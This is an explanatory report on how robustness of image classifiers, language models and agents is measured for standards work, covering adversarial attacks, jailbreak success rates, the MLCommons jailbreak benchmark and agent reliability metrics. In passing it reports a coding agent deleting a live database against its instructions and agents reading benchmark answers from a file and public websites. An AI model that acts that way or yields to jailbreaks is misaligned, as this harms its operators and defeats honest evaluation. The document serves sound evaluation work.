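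Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance (pronounced "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most popular test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and lorries. The usual ℓ∞ limit for these images is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can rise or fall by at most 8, a change most people would barely notice.

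A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the number of permitted changes can run to nearly 3,800 digits, far too many to try them all. Testers instead use an attack, a procedure that searches for a change that causes a mistake. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, the computer calculates how a tiny change in each colour value would affect the classifier's error. It moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. The image fails if the attack finds a change that causes a mistake, and otherwise counts as robust. A better attack might still have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

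The main public leaderboard is RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up because, after more than 3,000 papers, it was still often unclear which defences worked. It scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Their tutorial shows how the score depends on the attack, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and a model that classifies 46 of them correctly. Under ordinary PGD, the model still classifies 29 of the 50 correctly, a robust accuracy of 58%. An improved version of PGD makes it misclassify 19 of the 46, which leaves 27. A variant with a different error function causes one more error, lowering the same model's measured robust accuracy to 52%.

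In spring 2026 the best scores on RobustBench were as follows.

| Test images | Limit on the change | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

A model with no defence correctly classifies 94.78% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images and none of them under attack. The best defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. A well-known 2018 model trained this way scores 44.04% on the first test in the table. The leading model does much better, but still fails on more than a quarter of the images.

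These are the scoreboard's current figures, but they may be out of date for the field. As of July 2026, RobustBench listed no model newer than 2024. Its ImageNet list also omitted the models from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 percentage points.

Robustness of this kind also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models on RobustBench with undefended ones. Against undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. With only exact design matches, the range was 4 to 14 points. The loss also depends heavily on which undefended model is used for comparison. On ImageNet it averaged 8.5 points against the matching design and 17.9 points against the best undefended model. Researchers rarely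 publish these comparisons, so a buyer who reads that a robust model is 84% accurate cannot tell how much accuracy was lost in making it robust.

A provider under Article 15 must decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness, and the article gives no rule for that choice. A hospital whose images nobody attacks, for example, might be safer with the more accurate but less robust model.

### How stronger attacks overturned early defences

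Many defences from before 2021 scored much higher in their inventors' tests than in other people's. According to the *RobustBench* paper, a large study with AutoAttack gave almost every defence a lower score than its original publication had reported. Four of the defences from that period now score below 2% on CIFAR-10, including one that scores zero.

Often the defence had disabled the test without making the model robust. An attack like PGD needs a gradient to follow. If a defence adds a step that is flat or jumps abruptly, the gradient becomes useless and the attack fails, even though a different search could still find the damaging changes. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, describes this problem in a new defence with such a step. An ordinary test of it would give "a false sense of security", so Wang also built an attack that finds damaging images on several smoother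 stand-ins for the model and then tries them on the real one.

The scoreboard lists several defences whose scores fell when testers used such methods. A 2021 defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when testers used images made by attacking the older model it was built on. A 2020 defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under an attack that tries many random changes instead of using gradients. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but its score fell to 73.10% when testers replaced a non-smooth step in the model with a smooth approximation, which puts it second.

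Changing the attack can also reverse a ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists scores for a set of ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. Under PGD, a WideResNet model scores 48.4% and an XCiT model 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the XCiT model leads by 43.1% to 42.4%. That lead is only seven images, but RobustBench also ranks the XCiT model higher.

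A standards committee choosing an attack to test robustness has to weigh repeatability against finding more faults. ISO/IEC's drafting rules call for requirements that someone can objectively verify. A fixed attack like AutoAttack fits these rules well, since any laboratory can run it and should get nearly the same number. But developers can, by accident or on purpose, build products whose faults a fixed attack misses. An *adaptive* attack, which an expert designs for one particular model, finds more faults. Croce and colleagues observe that such attacks take a lot of time and are "not standardized by definition". Seven laboratories found no significant difference when CPSC compared two ways of dropping a helmet, but there is no reason to expect the same agreement between two experts who each design an attack on the same classifier.

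RobustBench deals with this by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation of their own while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that a fixed attack is mostly accurate enough for such defences, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. A committee could adopt the same restrictions, but it would then have no test for products that don't meet them. It could also add an automatic warning for defences whose weaknesses are hidden from attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a check that caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to have this problem, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

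### A certified radius

A mathematical proof of robustness avoids the arms race between attacks and defences, because it covers every attack that stays within a set limit on changes to the input, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019.

The method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Let *pA* be the probability of the most common category and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than

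*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the point on the bell curve with 90% of the area to its left, about 1.28. If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image moves all its noisy copies with it. In the worst case, a move of length *r* lowers the leader's position on the bell curve by *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.64 shifts each by 1.28. The leader then falls from 90% to 50% and the runner-up rises from 10% to 50%, so they tie, and any shorter move leaves the leader ahead.

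To score a product, a tester can calculate the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least a chosen value. The score counts only correct answers because the radius guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be very stable too.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computing. Nobody knows *pA* exactly, so the tester has to estimate it from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *pA* is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. That sample can't support a larger radius at that confidence, however stable the classifier is. More noise would increase the radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides details that the classifier needs, which reduces its accuracy.

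For small networks, other methods can calculate exactly how far a change to the input can spread through the layers, or at least put firm limits on it. RobustBench includes one such network, with five layers. Its developers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any permitted attack, and the best attack so far lowers its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers, a narrower range than is known for any other model near it on the list. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly, which is less than half the rate of an ordinary model and too low for practical use.

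### Blur, fog and new hospitals

Most changes in the real world have no attacker behind them. To imitate them, researchers take a set of test images and add blur, noise, snow or fog at five levels of severity. *Mean corruption error* summarises the results for ImageNet. For each type of corruption *c*, the tester adds up a classifier's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divides by the same total for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

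CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error is the average of CE(*c*) over 15 types of corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops hard corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

RobustBench reports plain average accuracy instead, but its figures give a rough idea of the scale. AlexNet gets 21.12% of the corrupted ImageNet pictures right, and a standard ResNet-50, a common classifier from 2015, gets 39.48%. Their error rates are 78.9% and 60.5%, so the ResNet-50 would score about 77%, which is its error rate divided by AlexNet's. The best model on the list would score about 41%. These scores are good for ranking research models, but they would be an odd pass mark for a product because they give its errors as a fraction of an obsolete network's, while a user's safety depends on how many errors there are.

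The simplest measure for a new setting is the drop in performance:

drop = performance on data like the training data − performance on data from the new setting

The tuberculosis study used this measure with AUROC. The measure doesn't require a special test or a distance limit, but it does require correctly labelled data from the place where people will use the system. For a rare or new disease, a developer may not have any before the product goes on sale. The result also goes out of date. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms. Its developers might have trained it on data from 2020, when a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and those signs were less common.

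A drop can also mislead someone comparing products. If one classifier falls from 95% to 88% in a new hospital and another falls from 84% to 82%, the second is more robust by this measure because its drop is smaller, but patients there would still be better off with the first.

### Why one score need not carry over to another

Adversarial training protects a model against the kinds of changes used in training, but sometimes makes it worse at handling others. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right. The three models with adversarial training got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, although all three do far better under attack. One explanation, which Croce and colleagues cite, is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse differences of light and dark, which fog washes out.

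Fog is an extreme case. Averaged over all the corruptions, adversarial training improves accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary model gets 73.46% right, while three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks get between 76.78% and 82.82%. But the best model on that list, at 92.78%, comes from work on corruptions and compression rather than attacks. A committee that used robust accuracy as a proxy for robustness in general would be misled about fog, which matters a lot in driving, even though the proxy holds on average.

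Protection also need not carry over between the two distance measures, because each limit permits changes that the other forbids. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by half the full scale, about 16 times the change that the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but covers an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The certified radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example would therefore not guarantee robustness on the standard ℓ∞ test, which would require a radius of 1.74.

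### Distance limits and real threats

The coloured patch that disabled a car's motion tracking would exceed any of these limits, because it changes a small part of the picture as much as the attacker likes. Poor lighting in a clinic would exceed them too, because it changes every pixel a great deal. Even brightening a whole picture by 9 steps out of 255, which few viewers would notice, breaks the usual ℓ∞ limit. Yet the limits allow a precise, separate adjustment to every colour value, which someone could make to a digital file but hardly to a road sign.

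The effect of a limit also depends on the size of the image. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each colour value moves by about 2.3 steps out of 255. In an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the same total change moves each value by about a third of a step. So a committee could not simply apply the number from RobustBench to mammograms. It would have to work out what an attacker could do to a mammogram, which depends on hospitals and their computer networks as well as on classifiers.

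Researchers have good reasons to use distance limits anyway. If a change is too small to see, the correct answer has not changed, so any new mistake is a real fault and nobody needs to relabel the images. The limits also let researchers compare results and prove claims about robustness. Some threats fit the limits fairly well. Freiesleben and Grote mention invisible noise that makes a classifier report harmless moles as malignant with high confidence, and someone with access to the image files could add it. An attacker may not need access to the model, because images that fool one model often fool another. But Croce and colleagues list security as only one of several reasons why distance limits are still interesting. The others are mostly benefits for research, such as models that are easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

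A classifier that fails within the test's limits has a fault, but whether that fault is dangerous depends on how the classifier is used. Even a classifier that passes the test may fail when somebody puts a sticker in front of the camera.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The main international documents on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, an overview, divides tests into three groups. According to Tamponi and colleagues, statistical methods check that performance drops only a limited amount from its level on a reference set of unchanged data. Formal methods give mathematical proofs, under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

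The measures for classifiers fit these groups only roughly.

| Measure | Closest group in ISO/IEC 24029 | What the tester has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under attack | Statistical if the attack is fixed; partly empirical if an expert designs it | The distance, the limit and the attack |
| Certified radius | Formal, but with statistical estimates of *pA* and *pB* | The noise level, the number of samples and the confidence |
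| Mean corruption error | Statistical | The corruptions, their severity and the reference model |
| Drop under distribution shift | Statistical | The performance metric and the new data |
| Trial in a real clinic or on a road | Empirical | The sites, the duration and who judges the results |

None of the measures has a built-in passing score, and Part 1 does not set one. CEN and CENELEC have adopted Part 1 for Europe, but as a Technical Report it sets no requirements. Part 2, which covers formal methods, had no European edition as of November 2025.

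Only Part 3 might give laboratories practical instructions. Tamponi and colleagues expected it to cover methods for testing robustness to both attacks and distribution shift, but they doubted that a single document could be specific enough for every use and proposed adding detailed standards for each sector. The draft's subtitle, "Methodology for the use of statistical methods", is narrower than their description. The draft reached the enquiry stage early in 2026. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates the British edition to 2 February, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the same text for Germany, at prices from €76.70. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often work from other definitions of robustness because the official ones are under copyright and not freely available.

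The series covers only neural networks, so a provider whose credit-scoring system uses decision trees will find no method in it. Publication of Part 3 alone would not give anyone a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Part 3 would first need a European edition, probably with changes to fit Article 15, and a citation in the Official Journal.

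## How is robustness measured in language models and agents?

Image tests limit how far an attacker can change each colour value, because a change too small to see should not alter the right answer. Text has no equivalent limit. A tester can count the words that differ between two prompts, but the count is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while "cancel my gym membership" and "I'd like to stop paying for the gym" mean much the same and share hardly any words. Scoring is also harder than for a classifier, which picks from a fixed list. A language model may refuse, comply, give half an answer or go off topic, and somebody has to decide which of these count as failures.

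Testers of language models keep the purpose of a prompt fixed and vary its wording. To test resistance to attack, they collect requests that a model should refuse, disguise them, and count how often the model complies. To test resistance to accidental changes, they reword ordinary instructions and check how many tasks the model still gets right. Both methods depend on human judgement about meaning. Tests on image models mostly avoid this by limiting how far an altered image can be from the original.

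### Attack success rate

The usual measure of resistance to attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw out forbidden behaviour that a test counts as successful. Researchers first used it for image classifiers and later for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form of it. For *n* forbidden requests and up to *K* responses to each,

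attack success rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[at least one response to request *i* counts as a success]

Some testers define attack success rate as the share of requests that produce at least one harmful response. Others divide the number of unsafe responses by the number of all responses under attack, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) does. Suppose a tester sends each of 100 requests ten times, and 20 of the requests produce one harmful response each. The attack success rate is 20% by the first definition and 2% by the second.

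Besides the model, the attack success rate depends on the set of requests, the attacker's budget, the number of tries, the model's text-generation settings, and the judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success).

### How repeated tries change the rate

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

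1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single try, about 10% for 10 tries and about 63% for 100. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same attack and report 1% and 63%, because one allowed a single try and the other allowed 100. A reader who thought the results came from two different models would conclude that one was far safer.

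The formula assumes that every request is equally hard and every try is independent. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1% per try, but the rate after 100 tries is also 1%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that near-identical tries, independent tries and tries that build on earlier failures give different curves, so a tester can't convert a single-try rate into a rate for many tries by arithmetic alone. It recommends choosing the number of tries before the test and reporting results both per try and in total.

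Model settings affect how much it helps to repeat a request. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 responses to each at many settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. With more randomness, many requests that had no real chance of succeeding gained a small one, and repeated tries turned those small chances into successes.

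It is hard to tell whether an attack method works better than repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study, which also counted a request as successful if any of about 50 tries worked, reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

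A standards committee has to base the number of tries on what a real attacker could do. A company that runs its own model can close an account after a dozen suspicious requests, but someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can keep trying as long as they like.

### Budgets, requests and judges

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the attacker's budget. On one model, an attack method allowed up to 25 responses per request beat another allowed only one by 32 percentage points. When they allowed both methods five responses and cut the first method's parallel searches from five to one, the first method trailed by 50 points. They tested small and mostly old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the model was the same throughout, so the reversal came from the test conditions.

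FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, measures how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models, under identical conditions, for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the search cost about $58 for one model and $278 for another, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because it combines the number of tries with the cost of each. But it applies to one set of tools, and better or cheaper tools would lower it even if the model stayed the same. FAR.AI takes failure to mean that a model lacks up-to-date safeguards, but presents the test as a minimum that an insecure model may still pass.

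The choice of requests matters because some "harmful" test prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests from a study of violations of AI companies' usage policies, and one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had concluded that OpenAI's models were especially easy to attack in this category. Such a test makes a model look unsafe if it answers acceptable questions and robust if it refuses them.

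Judges can disagree even more widely. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack method with two automatic judges. The first counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which gave 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%). The second, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4 out of 150 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request.

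A judge's mistakes affect the measured rate in a predictable way. If α is the true success rate,

expected measured rate = *h* α + *f* (1 − α)

where *h* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of all forbidden requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But with the first model it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, and with the second the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates are then 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe. Something similar has happened in practice. One research team found that its judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

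### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They say two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability.

They explain coherence with a medical trial, in which a higher two-year survival rate on a new drug than three-year survival rate on the old one wouldn't show that the new drug is better. One well-known jailbreak study made a similar comparison when it reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It counted a request as a success for its own method if the best of 392 responses passed, but allowed the rival only one response. A method that works on 1% of independent tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The new method may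 still be better, but these figures don't show that it is.

To avoid such comparisons, they want testers to write down a threat model that states what counts as a successful attack, which requests attackers are likely to make, and the conditions attackers work under, including how many tries they get. A standard could specify all of these, as the helmet rule specifies the anvil and the height of the drop.

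Measurement validity is harder to settle in a written standard because it depends on how often the judge errs on each model's outputs. Evaluators have to check the judge against human labels for every model they compare, and repeat the check when a new model writes in a different style. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely include this check.

### A shared jailbreak benchmark

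The most developed attempt at a common test comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. An early version, 0.5, covered 39 models, and MLCommons reported that all of them did worse under attack than on ordinary safety prompts. MLCommons (2026) followed it in February with a taxonomy of single-prompt attacks. It has eight categories, 17 narrower types and rules that assign each attack to exactly one type, so that testers can state which types a test covers and which it leaves out.

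Version 1.0 followed in October 2026. Maple and colleagues chose 24 harmful requests for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime and privacy, or 264 in all. They sent each request to eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised by known attacks. An automatic judge rated whether each response treated the harm as acceptable and whether it gave practical help, and the top mark on either scale usually made the response unsafe. The main result is the resilience gap:

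resilience gap = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. It separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary failures. For example, a model that is unsafe 20% of the time with or without an attack has a safety problem that the attack does not worsen.

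Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form the judge could not decode. Only the first would suggest good safeguards, and even then a model might be refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless prompts.

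The figures for single hazards are based on few responses. For violent crime, 24 requests to each of eight models gave 192 responses. Without attack, three of these were unsafe (1.56%), the lowest rate for any hazard. Under attack, the rate rose to 16.67%, one of the largest increases.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. On 859 responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. With those error rates, the formula above would give a perfectly safe model a measured rate of 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that Maple and colleagues report under attack. The judge's error rates on the benchmark itself must therefore have been different, but they are unknown, so the published rates can't be corrected. The human labels are also limited, because although nine reviewers agreed well on an initial 40 responses, only one person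 labelled each of the rest.

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as precise and rely on relative grades. They divide a model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model, and a result between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good". This cancels errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that vary between models. The grade also depends on how unsafe the reference model is. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, of 0.1%. One unsafe answer to the 264 unmodified requests is a rate of 0.38%, so a model can get "Excellent" on these requests only if it gives no unsafe answers.

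Results from different versions can't be compared either. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5, but MLCommons has since changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, so the fall to 7.57 points is not evidence that models have improved. The test also leaves out long conversations, images, agents and models available only through a company's own service.

MLCommons keeps the disguised prompts secret, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because developers could train a model to pass a published test. As a result, a model developer can't run the same test before certification to find out whether a model will fail, as a helmet maker can by building its own drop rig. MLCommons lets authorised auditors see the full evidence, and it has helped prepare an expert contribution on disclosure for a future ISO/IEC document, 42119-8.

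### The reliability of agents

Agents can do damage without an attacker. One coding assistant deleted a company's live database against its instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents handle ordinary variation rather than attacks. It derives twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1 and sorted into four groups, from the way aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability.

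| Group | What the tester does | What the metrics record |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task five times under the same conditions | Whether the outcome, the mix of actions, their order and the cost stay the same |
| Robustness | Makes tools fail, changes data formats, rewords instructions | How much accuracy the agent keeps under each change |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two |
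| Safety | Has a language model check the agent's actions against a list of rules | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is |

For a task *t* on which the agent succeeds in a share *pₜ* of its runs, outcome consistency is

(2*pₜ* − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Counting steady failure as consistent makes sense for someone deploying an agent, who can keep it away from tasks it always fails. But the score depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but in a small number of runs chance usually produces more of one result than the other, which raises the score. Such an agent will average 0.2 over five runs and 0.02 over 50. A standard that used this metric would have to fix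 the number of runs.

Each robustness metric is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under the change / ordinary accuracy, 1)

Because of the ceiling, an agent is not penalized for doing better under the change. As with the classifiers, a standard would also need an accuracy requirement.

The main predictability metric is the Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that fails at 90% confidence loses 0.81 on that task, while one that fails at 30% confidence loses 0.09. The separate metrics show a problem that an average can hide. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate overall but useless for deciding which results to check.

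Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety separately, as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of a breach)

The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. But the safety score has the same weakness. One agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public scoreboard, breaks a rule in 6% of its tasks, with roughly medium severity, and still scores 0.97 for safety.

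### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

The project's first version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that large gains in accuracy over two years came with only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research tasks involving web browsing and files. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

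In November 2026, accuracy on the tracker ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the scales differ. Every agent scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, and eight of the 15 had a perfect score for coping with failed tools, so this part of the reliability average had little room to rise. Predictability accounted for about three-quarters of the difference in reliability between the top and bottom agents.

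The evidence on consistency is more convincing, because scores had room to improve. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* shows that an agent with 34.7% accuracy on GAIA scores 0.72 for consistency, while one with 74.7% accuracy scores 0.63. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents also coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions, which is a problem for any product that takes instructions from the public.

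Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with 90% accuracy can differ greatly. If one always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but somebody has to check everything done by an agent that fails at random. Separate measurement would be unnecessary for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but point out that no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks.

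The two benchmarks are narrow and have had faults. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the results use only the remaining 26, and each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Wrong answer keys distort predictability most, because a confident agent's correct answer is marked wrong and the agent looks overconfident. On GAIA, the agents could reach the answers through a file in their working directory, and many had looked them up on public websites. The team closed these routes for the final version. It also corrected its formula for outcome consistency after four readers pointed out that the original formula scored every task without a unanimous result as zero.

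Other choices in the test setup may matter as much. Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which removes much of the randomness that users would encounter. A language model also judged the safety breaches, so judge error is a problem here too.

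*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four groups and adds two for systems that act on the outside world or retain memories: recoverability and governability. Longer lists make testing more expensive, especially when every task needs several runs. Statistical models may reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes one that uses the pattern of results across all tasks to improve the estimate for each. With five runs per task, its estimates came close to the success rates measured over 80 runs.

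### Accuracy beyond the benchmark

An agent that completes all 26 airline tasks in a test might still fail a 27th. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that testers often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is its performance on the wider class of questions that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

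The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which comes from some being harder than others, and *W* the variance within a question, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different tries. For *n* questions with *K* tries each, the squared standard errors are roughly

benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nK*)

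generalised accuracy: *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

Suppose two models each score 83% on 100 questions. The first always answers the same 83 correctly, while the second has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. With one try per question, the standard error for generalised accuracy is about 3.8 percentage points for both. With ten tries, the error falls to 1.2 points for the second model but stays at 3.8 for the first, because the first model's results depend entirely on which questions the benchmark contains. Only adding more questions would reduce the first model's error.

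Keller and colleagues estimate these variances with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI testers seldom use. In its simplest form, it is

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The method treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which allows it to estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On the set about reading simple tables, a model tended to get the same result each time it answered a given question, and results varied mostly between questions. On the set about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, a difference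 that the average scores don't show.

The distinction can also change a ranking. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer could be sure which model did better on the test without knowing which would do better in use. Generalised accuracy is usually the relevant measure for a safety standard, because users will ask questions that the testers never wrote.

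The mixed model gives narrower error margins than simpler methods, but it needs more assumptions, and testers can check only some of them. The hardest assumption to defend is that the questions resemble a fair sample of the wider class. MLCommons, for instance, chose its harmful requests from those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely and most of the rest had answered safely. This is a sensible way to find requests on which an attack could make a difference, but no statistical model can turn the results into a failure rate for the requests people actually send.

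## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark can have plenty of questions, a fixed number of tries and narrow error margins, and still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale shows nearly the same number each time a person steps on it, but that number is a poor guide to the person's health. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept (the "construct") that its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of abstract qualities such as safety and robustness need strong construct validity. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found problems with the concepts, tasks and scores that undermine the benchmarks' conclusions. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers may be unable to tell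 whether one model scored higher than another by chance.

### From a harm to a label

Suppose a committee wants to limit how often chatbots help people poison each other. It can't count poisonings in a laboratory, so it relies on a chain of substitutes:

1. Real harm: someone follows a chatbot's instructions and poisons a neighbour.
2. Harmful output: the chatbot gives instructions that would work.
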